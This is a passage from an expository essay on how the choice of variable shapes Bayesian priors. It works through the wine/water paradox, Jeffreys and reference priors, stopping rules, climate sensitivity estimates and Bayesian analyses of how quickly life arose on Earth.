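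| What is uniform | Probability that wine-to-water is at most 2 | Probability of more water than wine |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of wine to water | 0.625 | 1/4 |
| Ratio of water to wine | 0.938 | 3/4 |
| Amount of either liquid, with a fixed total | 0.833 | 1/2 |
| Logarithm of either ratio | 0.815 | 1/2 |
| Position along the curve of one ratio plotted against the other | 0.764 | 1/2 |

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, attribute the same figure, 0.764, to Marc Burock, who applied the principle to a ratio and its inverse jointly. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers several solutions and argues that a probability means nothing apart from its sample space, the set of possible outcomes to which the event belongs.

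Parker and Jeynes propose a probability of 0.816. They give the wine-to-water ratio an exponentially falling density and set its steepness by Benford's law, the observation that numbers in many real data sets tend to begin with small digits. Their median for the ratio is 1.11, and they say the inverse ratio has the same median. That is impossible, because a median of 1.11 for wine-to-water implies a median of 1/1.11, or 0.90, for water-to-wine. Applying their density to the inverse ratio gives 0.869 for the original event, so their answer still depends on which ratio they use.

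According to Parker and Jeynes, Michael Deakin reviewed the proposals by Mikkelson and Burock and concluded that the problem could have any answer from 1/2 to 1. Requiring the two liquids to be treated alike leads to the same range. This requirement sets the probability of a ratio below 1 at 1/2, so the probability of a ratio below 2 must be at least 1/2. But it doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided between ratios from 1 to 2 and ratios above 2.

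Mikkelson's 0.833 and the log-uniform 0.815 are close only because the range is narrow. If the ratio could lie anywhere from 1/1,000 to 1,000, the two priors would differ much more. The probability that the mixture contains at least 100 times as much of one liquid as the other, by volume, would be under 2% if the share of wine is uniform and 1/3 if the logarithm of the ratio is uniform.

Mikkelson defends his choice of variable by claiming that amounts are basic, a claim that relies on knowledge of how liquids behave. People pour wine and water by volume, the volumes roughly add up, and the ratio results from the pouring. Parker and Jeynes report Burock's objection that Mikkelson had quietly introduced extra information. A defender could answer that anyone who understands the words "wine" and "water" already has this information. But the conflict between 5/8 and 15/16 remains even if the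 question mentions only two positive numbers, each the inverse of the other and each between 1/3 and 3. Without liquids in the question, there are no amounts to treat as basic.

Knowing that the numbers describe liquids doesn't quite settle the probability either. Mikkelson's answer of 5/6 assumes a fixed total volume. If someone instead pours wine from one full litre bottle and water from another, with each amount independently equally likely to be anything from zero to a litre, the probability among mixtures in the permitted range is 7/8. If a drinks machine had a dial for the ratio, that would be a reason to put the uniform prior on the ratio itself.

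It is also hard to say which variable is basic for the cubes. One could choose the edge because the formulas for area and volume start from it. But workers who cast each cube from a measured quantity of molten iron control its volume, while workers who saw cubes from bars control the edge. Van Fraassen doesn't say how the factory makes its cubes.

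## Jeffreys and reference priors

Someone who knows how a factory makes its cubes has a reason to prefer one variable over another. Statisticians have developed rules for choosing a prior that rely instead on knowing how data about the unknown quantity will arise. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, published the best-known rule in 1946. This rule is easiest to follow for a coin that may be biased.

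### A coin of unknown bias

Let p be the probability that the coin lands heads, and suppose it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A uniform prior on p gives a probability of 1/2 that the coin favours tails. We could instead describe the coin by its odds of heads, p/(1 − p), which lie between 1/9 and 9. The coin favours tails when the odds are below 1, and a uniform prior on the odds gives this a probability of (1 − 1/9) / (9 − 1/9), or 1/10.

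Taking the logarithm of the odds restores the symmetry between heads and tails, but a uniform prior on the log odds still differs from a uniform prior on p. With p limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, the probability that p is below 0.2 is 0.125 if p is uniform and 0.185 if the log odds are uniform. Without those limits, the uniform prior on the log odds is improper. Statisticians call this improper prior Haldane's prior, and its density for p is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

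### Fisher information

For s heads in n tosses, in a particular order, the *likelihood function* of p is p^s (1 − p)^(n − s). Statisticians usually work with its logarithm. If the log-likelihood curves sharply at its peak, values of p slightly away from the peak fit the data much worse, so the data determine p closely. If the peak is nearly flat, many values fit about equally well.

*Fisher information* is the average of this curvature over the data that an experiment could produce:

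I(θ) = −E[ d² ln p(x|θ) / dθ² ]

Here θ is the unknown, x stands for the data, and E is an average taken as if θ were the true value.

For a single toss, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The log-likelihood is x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p), and minus its second derivative is x/p² + (1 − x)/(1 − p)². The average of x is p, so

I(p) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

An experiment with n tosses has n times as much information as one toss. The information is lowest for a fair coin and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads has a standard error of 0.05, but for a coin with p = 0.01 it is only 0.01. Coins with p = 0.01 and p = 0.05 are therefore much easier to tell apart than coins with p = 0.48 and p = 0.52.

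### The Jeffreys rule

Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. If φ is another variable for the same unknown, the chain rule gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², and therefore

√I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|

This is the change-of-variable rule for densities. (The chain rule also produces a term containing the first derivative of the log-likelihood, but its average is zero.) Two people who apply the Jeffreys rule to different variables therefore get the same probabilities.

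For the coin, the *Jeffreys prior* is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). This is Beta(1/2, 1/2), where Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.205 that p is below 0.1, while the uniform prior gives 0.1. Applying Jeffreys' rule to the odds, o = p/(1 − p), gives a density of 1/(π√o (1 + o)). This also gives a probability of 0.205 that the odds are below 1/9, which is equivalent to p being below 0.1.

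The Jeffreys prior is itself uniform in one variable, the angle whose sine is √p. Equal steps in this angle are about equally easy to detect by tossing the coin, wherever they start. Using the Jeffreys rule therefore amounts to applying the principle of indifference to the variable in which the experiment is equally sensitive everywhere.

Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, trace the rule to measures of distance between probability distributions. Two values of p are far apart if they predict noticeably different results, and this distance is the same whether we label the coins by probability or by odds. When the two values are very close, these distances reduce to Fisher information. Robert and colleagues add that Jeffreys gave no reason for the rule beyond invariance when he introduced it in his book.

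### Waiting times and scales

Suppose an event happens at an unknown rate λ, and the time t until it occurs is exponentially distributed. The density of t is λe^(−λt), so the log-likelihood is ln λ − λt. Its negative second derivative with respect to λ is 1/λ², whatever the value of t. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this, which is 1/λ. If we use the average waiting time μ = 1/λ as the parameter instead, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/μ.

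The same result holds for any *scale parameter*, a quantity σ that stretches the whole distribution of the data, as the standard deviation does for measurement errors with a known mean. Doubling σ doubles the typical error, which shifts the logarithm of the error's size by ln 2. This shift is equally easy to detect whatever the starting value of σ. The Fisher information for ln σ is therefore constant, so the prior is uniform over ln σ and its density for σ is proportional to 1/σ.

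This is the same log-uniform prior that came from indifference to the unit of measurement. It is improper here too, but one observed waiting time is enough to make the posterior for λ proper.

### No heads in ten tosses

The choice between the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior makes little difference if a coin gives five heads in ten tosses, because both then give an even chance of heads on the next toss. The choice matters more if all ten tosses are tails. The likelihood is then (1 − p)^10, and multiplying it by each prior gives the following posteriors.

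| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(1, 11) | Beta(1/2, 10.5) |
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 1/12 = 0.083 | 1/22 = 0.045 |
| Median of p | 0.061 | 0.022 |
| Probability that p is below 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Value that p is below with probability 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Haldane's prior gives no answer at all, since its posterior still has an infinite total near zero.

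After 1,000 tosses without a head, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/1,002 under the uniform prior and 1/2,002 under the Jeffreys prior. Both probabilities are small, but the first remains almost twice the second however many more tails follow.

### Tossing until the first head

These calculations assumed that the experimenter had decided on ten tosses in advance. Suppose instead that the experimenter tosses until the first head and records the number of tosses, y. The log-likelihood is ln p + (y − 1) ln(1 − p), and minus its second derivative is 1/p² + (y − 1)/(1 − p)². The average of y is 1/p, so the Fisher information becomes

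I(p) = 1/(p²(1 − p))

and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2). Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give a general formula that explains the change. The information in an experiment is the information in one observation multiplied by the expected number of observations. A coin that rarely lands heads needs more tosses to produce one, so this experiment is especially informative about small values of p, and the prior gives them more weight.

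Suppose that the first head comes on the tenth toss. An experimenter who planned to toss until the first head and one who planned exactly ten tosses could both see this sequence, and the likelihood would be p(1 − p)^9 in both cases. With the prior for a fixed number of tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 3/22, or 0.136. With the prior for tossing until the first head, it is 2/21, or 0.095. These probabilities differ only because the experimenters had different plans for when to stop.

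The difference is smaller in larger samples. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a particle physics example in which 10 of 100 recorded events pass a selection. With the Jeffreys prior for each plan, a physicist who planned to record 100 events would estimate the pass rate at 0.104, while one who planned to stop at the tenth pass would estimate it at just under 0.100.

The choice of experiment matters most when the event has not happened. If someone who plans to toss a coin until the first head has seen ten tails so far, the Jeffreys prior for that experiment gives a posterior with an infinite total, which can't be turned into probabilities. For a rate λ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/λ if we wait for one event, but to 1/√λ if we count events over a fixed period, because the expected count is proportional to λ. If nothing happens in t years, the 1/λ prior also gives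 a posterior with an infinite total, but the 1/√λ prior gives a probability of 0.71 that the next t years will also pass without an event. A constant prior gives 0.50.

### The likelihood principle

Many Bayesians accept the *likelihood principle*, the view that all the information the data provide about an unknown is in the likelihood function. Two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should therefore lead to the same conclusions. The Jeffreys rule violates this principle because it uses Fisher information, which is an average over all the results an experiment could have had. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) treats this as a key limitation of the rule.

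Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in the 1940s, called it an error to let the prior depend on the design of the study. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), he argued that Jeffreys regarded the chance of heads as real, so a person's ignorance of it should not depend on how anyone plans to study it. Lindley found the error surprising because Jeffreys had condemned significance tests for using results that did not occur. He attributed it to a search for an objective definition of ignorance, even though scientists with limited data disagree. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Robert and his co-authors agreed that the point was crucial and said they had missed it.

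Some objective Bayesians, who want priors to follow from the statistical model and not from personal opinion, have not accepted this criticism. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) quotes the statisticians Box and Tiao, who found it unsurprising that inferences differ under different sampling rules, or at least "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) defends their position by arguing that such a prior reflects how informative the data is expected to be. On this view, the prior should rise more steeply towards small values of p if the experiment takes longer when heads are rare.

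Objective Bayesians often want a 95% posterior interval to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The stopping rule affects how often it does, because it determines which results can occur, so a prior meant to give the right success rate has to take the stopping rule into account. In *Modification of Bayesian Updating*, the posterior probability for a pair of experiments matched the success rate much better with a Jeffreys prior calculated for both together than with one calculated for either alone. However, a statistician who adds a second experiment then has to go back and change the prior, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating the first posterior becomes the new prior.

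This defence works if a prior is a device for getting reliable intervals from a given experiment, but not if it is supposed to describe what someone believes about the coin. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) makes this distinction. Few people who know nothing about a coin think that extreme biases are much more probable than moderate ones, or would bet as if they were. Statisticians use the Jeffreys prior for its invariance and its performance in repeated use. But the principle of indifference was meant to describe a state of knowledge, so Lindley's objection still applies to anyone who offers the Jeffreys rule as a repaired version of that principle.

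### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed another way to make a prior objective in 1979. His *reference prior* is the one under which the data are expected to add the most information. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made the idea rigorous. For a prior q and data x, the expected information is

∫∫ q(θ) p(x|θ) ln[ p(θ|x) / q(θ) ] dx dθ

The logarithm compares the posterior density with the prior density. Its average over the posterior measures how far the data have moved the distribution, and the formula averages this over the data that the prior and the model predict. Someone already certain of θ expects to learn nothing, so their expected information is zero. Changing the variable multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so reference priors for a single unknown are invariant.

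Berger and colleagues consider this quantity for k independent repetitions of the whole experiment, rather than just one, and let k grow without limit, so that the data would eventually reveal θ completely. In the limit, the expected information measures everything about θ that is unknown at the start. It usually becomes infinite, so they compare priors by the difference in their expected information and require that no rival prior have higher expected information in the limit.

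With many repetitions of a well-behaved experiment, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(k I(θ)). The expected information is then approximately

½ ln(k/2πe) + ∫ q(θ) ln[ √I(θ) / q(θ) ] dθ

The first term is the same for every prior. The second term is largest when q is proportional to √I(θ), which is the Jeffreys prior. Reference priors for one unknown parameter therefore agree with the Jeffreys rule under fairly general conditions, and they depend on the stopping rule in the same way.

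Reference priors also cover some cases where the Jeffreys rule fails. Berger and colleagues consider a triangular distribution between 0 and 1 with its peak at an unknown point θ. The formula for Fisher information gives a negative number, so there is no Jeffreys prior. They could not derive the reference prior exactly, but they calculated it numerically at 13 points, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) fitted the results almost perfectly.

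### Several unknowns

Jeffreys noticed that his rule could go wrong when a model had more than one unknown. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of 100 objects twice on the same scale. The unknowns are the 100 weights and the standard deviation σ of the errors. For m unknown weights, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/σ^(m + 1), which strongly favours small values of σ. The estimate of the error variance then tends to be about half the true value, and weighing more objects twice does not correct it. In such cases Jeffreys used 1/σ instead.

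A prior can give a reasonable posterior for each unknown but a poor one for a combination of them. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives an example with many unknown means, each measured once with an error variance of 1. The Jeffreys prior is constant and gives a sensible posterior for each mean, but not for the average of the squared means. Measurement error makes the squared measurements too large by 1 on average, and the remaining uncertainty about each mean adds another 1 to the posterior estimate. If all the means are zero, the posterior for the average square concentrates sharply around 2 instead of 0.

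Bernardo's solution was to rank the unknowns by interest. With two unknowns, the statistician first holds the quantity of interest fixed and finds a reference prior for the other. The statistician then averages over the other unknown, which leaves a model with only the quantity of interest, and finds a reference prior for that. With more unknowns, the statistician repeats these steps, taking the unknowns one at a time in ranked order. In the weighing example, this gives 1/σ when σ is the quantity of interest. The ranking affects the result because a prior that is good for one quantity may be bad for another.

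Berger and colleagues give an example with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, so the two categories that contain all the data have a combined probability of only 4/503, or about 0.008. A uniform prior adds a whole observation to each category and gives those two even less. The total that the Jeffreys prior adds grows with the number of categories, so dividing the possibilities more finely can make the prior outweigh the same data, much as finer divisions changed the probability of life around Sirius.

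A reference prior for one category at a time gives much more sensible estimates for the categories with data, 0.625 and 0.375. But it also gives 0.125 to each of the 998 empty categories when that category is the one of interest, so the 1,000 estimates sum to almost 126 instead of 1. Each estimate comes from a separate analysis with its own prior, so no single analysis contradicts itself, but nobody could hold all the estimates at once. The probabilities for the colour of Keynes's book had the same problem.

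For someone interested in all the categories, Berger and colleagues recommend adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each one. The two categories with data then get probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. Berger and colleagues say they know of no example with several unknowns in which they would recommend the Jeffreys prior.

### Many parameters and limited data

Scientific models often have many parameters whose individual effects are nearly invisible in the data. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) studies what the Jeffreys prior does in such models. In its main example, a radioactive source contains several substances that decay at different unknown rates, and someone measures the total activity at 26 points in time. With three decay rates, the Jeffreys prior gives a reasonable fit. With 26 rates and the same data, it pulls the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations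 away from the best fit.

This happens because, with several parameters, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures volume in units of distinguishable steps. A direction less than one step long makes no detectable difference, but its length still multiplies the volume. Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a long cone in which only the position along the axis is measurable. If the cone has 26 dimensions, its unobservable cross-section grows as the 25th power of the distance from the tip, and so does the prior density for the position. Doubling that distance multiplies the density by more than 30 million.

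Abbott and Machta propose maximizing the same quantity as reference priors do, but calculating it for the amount of data the experiment will actually produce. The resulting prior usually puts all its weight on separate points, and in their examples the extra decay rates hardly affected it. It approaches the Jeffreys prior as the data increase, but getting close can take an enormous amount of data. If one combination of parameters has 10^−10 times the effect of another, an experimenter would need about 10^20 repetitions to measure both equally well. Reference priors rely on the same limit, so the argument applies to them too, although Abbott and Machta's numerical comparisons use the Jeffreys prior.

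Their proposal also has drawbacks. The prior depends on the planned amount of data, which anyone who agrees with Lindley will object to, and it is hard to calculate. The evidence comes from simulated models, and Abbott and Machta say the bias was not extreme in one of them, an enzyme reaction with only three rate constants. They argue that many real models have a similar structure, which is plausible, but the size of the bias will depend on the model.

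The Jeffreys prior helps in some models with many parameters. Logistic regression estimates how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and ordinary estimates of those effects are biased in small samples. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, describe an established correction that multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior and takes the parameter values that maximize the product. With a fixed number of parameters and n observations, the remaining bias shrinks like 1/n², compared with the usual 1/n. In a large computer experiment where the number of parameters grew in proportion to the observations, they found that a simple rescaling of these estimates was very accurate on average. This is compatible with Abbott and Machta's result, because Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz used the prior to correct a single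 best estimate, while Abbott and Machta averaged over the whole posterior.

### A number without an experiment

Both rules start from a likelihood. Van Fraassen's question about the cubes has none, because nobody measures a cube. If someone plans to measure one, the Jeffreys prior depends on the instrument. A ruler with the same typical error at every length makes the Fisher information constant for edge length, so the prior is uniform over edge length and the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. A balance with the same typical error at every weight makes the prior uniform over weight, and therefore over volume, so the probability is 1/8. If the error is a fixed percentage of the size, the prior is log-uniform, which again can be normalized only if the cubes have a minimum size above zero.

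The instrument is at least a fact about the world, so choosing the variable to match it is less arbitrary than choosing by taste. But the Jeffreys prior can change when a customer replaces a ruler with a balance, even though the sizes of the factory's cubes do not. The invariance of the Jeffreys rule guarantees only that people who assume the same experiment will agree, whichever variable they use.

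There is no repeatable experiment from which to calculate Fisher information for the year AGI will arrive or the training compute it will take. A forecaster can supply a model by treating each year as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, where every trial so far has failed, and then use the Jeffreys prior for that chance. The forecaster could equally treat each doubling of compute as a trial, and the Jeffreys rule doesn't determine which to use.

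## Climate sensitivity and the origin of life

The choice of variable has changed published estimates in two scientific disputes, one about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and the other about how readily life begins on a planet like Earth.

### Two descriptions of the climate's response

*Climate sensitivity*, written S, is the eventual rise in average global temperature when the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The doubling at first leaves the planet taking in about 4 watts per square metre more than it sends back to space. The planet then warms until it sends out enough extra energy to restore the balance. The *feedback parameter*, λ, is the extra energy it sends out for each degree of warming, so

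S = F/λ

where F is the initial imbalance of about 4 watts per square metre. If λ is 2, the planet warms by 2 °C, and if λ is 1, it warms by 4 °C. Melting ice, for example, exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, which lowers λ and raises S.

S and λ are reciprocals up to a constant. Since λ = F/S, the size of dλ/dS is F/S², and the change-of-variable rule gives

p_S(S) = p_λ(F/S) × F/S²

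If the prior on λ is uniform, the density of S is proportional to 1/S², so the density at 6 °C is a quarter of the density at 3 °C.

Suppose F is 4 and S lies between 1 and 10 °C. Then λ lies between 0.4 and 4, and S is above 5 °C exactly when λ is below 0.8.

| Prior | Probability that S is above 5 °C | Median of S |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in S | 5/9 = 56% | 5.5 °C |
| Log-uniform in either | ln 2 / ln 10 = 30% | 3.2 °C |
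| Uniform in λ | 0.4/3.6 = 11% | 1.8 °C |

### The dispute over a uniform prior on S

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Constraining climate forecasts* that nobody can estimate climate sensitivity (S) from observations alone. Researchers also need models that relate S to observable quantities, and they must make choices about those models' unknown properties. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) cites Frame and colleagues for the view that a uniform prior on S represents ignorance about S. One reason for this view is that a uniform prior on the feedback parameter λ makes high sensitivities improbable before anyone has looked at the data.

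The paper became influential. In *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014), a critic of the uniform prior on S, traces the paper to a 2004 workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Lewis describes it as a justification for using that prior in the IPCC's 2007 report, and argues that it was faulty.

James Annan, a climate scientist, also criticized the paper, but he praised it in *comment on frame et al* (2006) for showing that different "apparently natural and plausible" descriptions of ignorance can lead to markedly different conclusions from the same evidence, especially when the evidence is weak.

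Annan and Hargreaves published a fuller objection in 2011, after many recent studies had given a probability of more than 5% to sensitivities above 6 °C. In their abstract, which Curry reproduces in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), they report that they examined the assumptions behind these estimates and found the properties of the popular uniform prior unacceptable. Carbon Brief's *a tail of climate sensitivity* quotes their conclusion that the "long fat tail" of high values "simply disappears" in their own analysis, which put the upper 95% limit close to 4 °C.

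A uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C gives a probability of 1/2 that S is above 10 °C. In the comments on the 2015 blog discussion *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity*, a reader asked whether anyone, before running a model, really finds values from 10 to 20 °C as believable as values from 0 to 10 °C. The reader thought basic knowledge of the greenhouse effect largely ruled out values above 10 °C. A wide uniform prior on S therefore amounts to a strong opinion about dangerous warming that few climate scientists hold.

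### Why the upper limit matters

This disagreement can persist for a long time as data accumulate, because a large difference in S may correspond to a small difference in λ. A fall in λ from 2 to 1.6 raises S from 2 to 2.5 °C, while an equal fall from 0.8 to 0.4 raises S from 5 to 10 °C.

The physical evidence that Sherwood and colleagues gathered about individual feedbacks gives a normal distribution for λ (written as a positive number), with a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 0.44. If we treat this as the likelihood and take F to be exactly 4, we can calculate the probability that S is above 6 °C under each prior.

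| Highest S allowed | Uniform prior on S | Uniform prior on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 23% | 6% |
| 20 °C | 35% | 7% |
| 100 °C | 54% | 7% |

Sensitivities of 10, 20 and 100 °C correspond to λ values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.04. These differ by less than one standard deviation, so they are hard to tell apart on the evidence. As S increases without limit, λ approaches zero and the likelihood levels off at about 1.3% of its peak. A uniform prior on S with no upper limit therefore gives a posterior with an infinite total. If the researcher sets a limit, the answer depends heavily on its value.

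### More evidence and a physical argument

Sherwood and 24 colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, combined the evidence about individual feedbacks with the temperature record since the nineteenth century and with evidence from much colder and warmer periods in Earth's past. Their S is projected from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in CO2, so it largely excludes very slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets. Their main calculation used a uniform prior on λ, but they repeated it with a uniform prior on S up to 20 °C. They also tried each prior without the evidence about individual feedbacks.

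| Evidence | Uniform prior on | Median S | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | λ | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| All | S | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without feedback evidence | λ | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without feedback evidence | S | 3.7 °C | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

With all the evidence, switching from a uniform prior on λ to a uniform prior on S raises the median by 0.4 °C and the 95th percentile by 1 °C. Without the evidence about feedbacks, the same switch raises the 95th percentile by 1.7 °C. The effect on forecasts for this century is smaller. In an intermediate emissions scenario, the median warming from around 1995 to late this century is 1.8 °C with a uniform λ and 2.0 °C with a uniform S.

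Different types of evidence exclude different values of climate sensitivity. The temperature record is the strongest evidence against low values, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age is the strongest evidence against high ones. So although each type alone allows a wide range, the values that fit all of them lie fairly close together.

Sherwood and colleagues also had a physical reason to prefer the feedback parameter λ, which is a sum of separate effects, including those of clouds, water vapour, and snow and ice. They divided λ into six parts and gave each an independent, wide uniform prior. The resulting prior on λ is roughly uniform over the range that matters.

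A uniform prior on S is hard to reconcile with this physical model. High sensitivities require λ to be close to zero, and a prior can make them probable by making the six parts likely to cancel out. In the version Sherwood and colleagues used, the correlation between any one part and the sum of the other five was −0.83. A scientist who learned something about ice would then have to revise their estimate for clouds, even without new observations of clouds. Sherwood and colleagues knew of no evidence for a general link of this kind. They also considered making all six parts very small, but this would give an extremely low prior probability to the likely values of some feedbacks, including the well-understood increase in radiation from any object as it warms.

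This is a good argument for λ, but it relies on knowledge of how the climate works. Whether the parts are independent also matters more than the exact shape of their priors. Sherwood and colleagues report similar results with other broad priors, as long as the parts remain independent.

The Jeffreys rule gives a prior that is uniform in whichever variable scientists measure with a constant typical error, as with the ruler and the balance. That variable could be λ, but it is S if they know exactly how much extra energy the planet received and the only error is in the temperature change, which is proportional to S. Real studies have errors in both the energy and the temperature.

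Applying the Jeffreys rule to all the evidence together, with the same inputs and some corrections to the likelihoods, raises the median only from 3.1 to 3.2 °C and the 95th percentile from 4.7 to about 5.1 °C. Changing the inputs has a larger effect: the same method gives a median of about 2.2 °C if low clouds amplify warming less than Sherwood and colleagues assumed and several other inputs also change. Climate scientists can therefore still disagree considerably about S, but the disagreement now depends more on how they interpret the evidence than on which prior they choose.

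### How readily life begins

Scientists have much less evidence about *abiogenesis*, the origin of life from non-living matter, than about climate sensitivity. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many writers have taken this as a sign that life begins easily on habitable planets. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested that inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*.

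In their model, life arises on a habitable but lifeless planet at a constant average rate of r times per billion years. They also accounted for a selection effect. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce anyone who could ask about its origin. If this always takes a long time, people will find themselves only on planets where life started early, even if life rarely starts at all.

Their "optimistic" case assumes that life arose within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, and that it had to arise within 3 billion years for humans to exist by now. The likelihood is the probability that life met the first deadline, provided that it met the second:

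(1 − e^(−0.2r)) / (1 − e^(−3r))

If r is very large, life almost certainly began early and the likelihood is close to 1. If r is tiny, life almost certainly began only once. That single event was equally likely to happen at any time in the 3 billion years, so the chance that it happened in the first 0.2 billion is 1/15. The observation can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of at most 15, even if the low rate is one origin in the observable universe.

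That factor falls to 1.1 if life took up to 0.8 billion years to arise and had only 0.9 billion available. It would be 300 if life had begun within 10 million years, but Spiegel and Turner stress that there is no direct evidence for such a quick start.

They compared priors uniform in r, in log r and in 1/r, which is the average wait for life to begin. The table uses their optimistic case and shows the probability that r is below 1, meaning an average wait of more than a billion years. The assumed maximum rate is 1,000 per billion years, and the assumed minimum for the last two priors is 0.001.

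| Uniform prior on | Before the observation | After the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate r | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm of r | 50% | 9% |
| Average wait 1/r | 99.9% | 99% |

(Spiegel and Turner report about 12% for the logarithmic prior, but their formula gives 9% with these values.)

People who put a uniform prior on the rate at which life arises are almost certain that life begins quickly, while those who put one on the waiting time are almost certain that it does not. Both groups were about as certain before they considered how early life began on Earth. Only under the logarithmic prior can that observation change the answer much, and Spiegel and Turner prefer this prior because they don't know even the rate's order of magnitude.

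But the logarithmic prior needs a lower limit, as it did for van Fraassen's cubes, and the probability that r is below 1 depends on that limit. It rises from 9% to 24% if the limit is a rate of 10^−11 per billion years, roughly one origin of life in our galaxy, and to 38% if the limit is 10^−22, roughly one in the observable universe. It approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero.

Spiegel and Turner also found a hidden choice of variable in a 2002 paper by Lineweaver and Davis, who had concluded that life is probably common on Earth-like planets. Lineweaver and Davis had implicitly assigned a uniform prior to q, the probability that life arises within a billion years. Small values of q nearly equal r, so this prior made very low rates improbable. Spiegel and Turner argue that the conclusion came almost entirely from this choice rather than from the early appearance of life.

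### Kipping's odds

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) treats the arrival of intelligence as a second random event with its own unknown rate, instead of assuming a fixed deadline for life to begin. It gives odds of at least 3:1 that life begins quickly rather than slowly, and odds of 3:2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the first result with new evidence. He compares a hypothesis on which life begins quickly, relative to the lifetime of Earth's biosphere, with one on which it begins slowly. This comparison does not require a prior over all possible rates. If T is the total time for which Earth can support life, and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

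T/(2t)

The formula follows from the case that is least favourable to a quick start, in which intelligence almost never evolves. If life begins immediately, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time between 0 and T, so its density at the present moment is 1/T. If life also begins very slowly, all pairs of dates are equally likely as long as life comes before intelligence and both come before T. These pairs form a triangle of area T²/2. The density for life starting before t and intelligence arriving now is therefore 2t/T², and dividing 1/T by this gives T/(2t). (Kipping has a second formula for when T is too short for this one to apply.)

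He takes T to be 5.3 billion years, of which about 4.4 billion have passed.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds of a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.7 | 3.8:1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 8.7:1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13:1 |

The last universal common ancestor is the most recent organism from which all known life descends. A 2024 study estimated its age from differences between genes, calibrated with fossils and isotope records. The resulting odds exceed 10:1, a common threshold for "strong evidence".

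Kipping also tested other assumptions. With the new date, the odds stay above 11:1 whatever the remaining lifetime of the biosphere. The odds would still be 10:1 if an unknown civilization had existed 535 million years ago, and could fall to 9:1 if life began on Mars and travelled to Earth. The date itself is a greater weakness. Its uncertainty alone gives the odds a 68% interval from 9.9:1 to 18.4:1, and Kipping acknowledges that the estimate is recent and may not survive scrutiny. He also notes that conditions like those on the early Earth could be very rare, in which case life could be rare even if it begins quickly wherever those conditions exist.

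Kipping's 13:1 is close to the factor of 15 in Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, which they considered borderline. The two analyses therefore differ less about the strength of the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Both numbers measure how much an observation should change the odds between two extreme hypotheses, so the resulting probability still depends on the prior. If a quick and a slow start were equally probable beforehand, 13:1 makes a quick start 93% probable. If a chemist thought a quick start only 1% probable beforehand, 13:1 raises that to 12%. Starting from even odds applies the principle of indifference to just two hypotheses and leaves out all the rates in between.

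### A second origin of life

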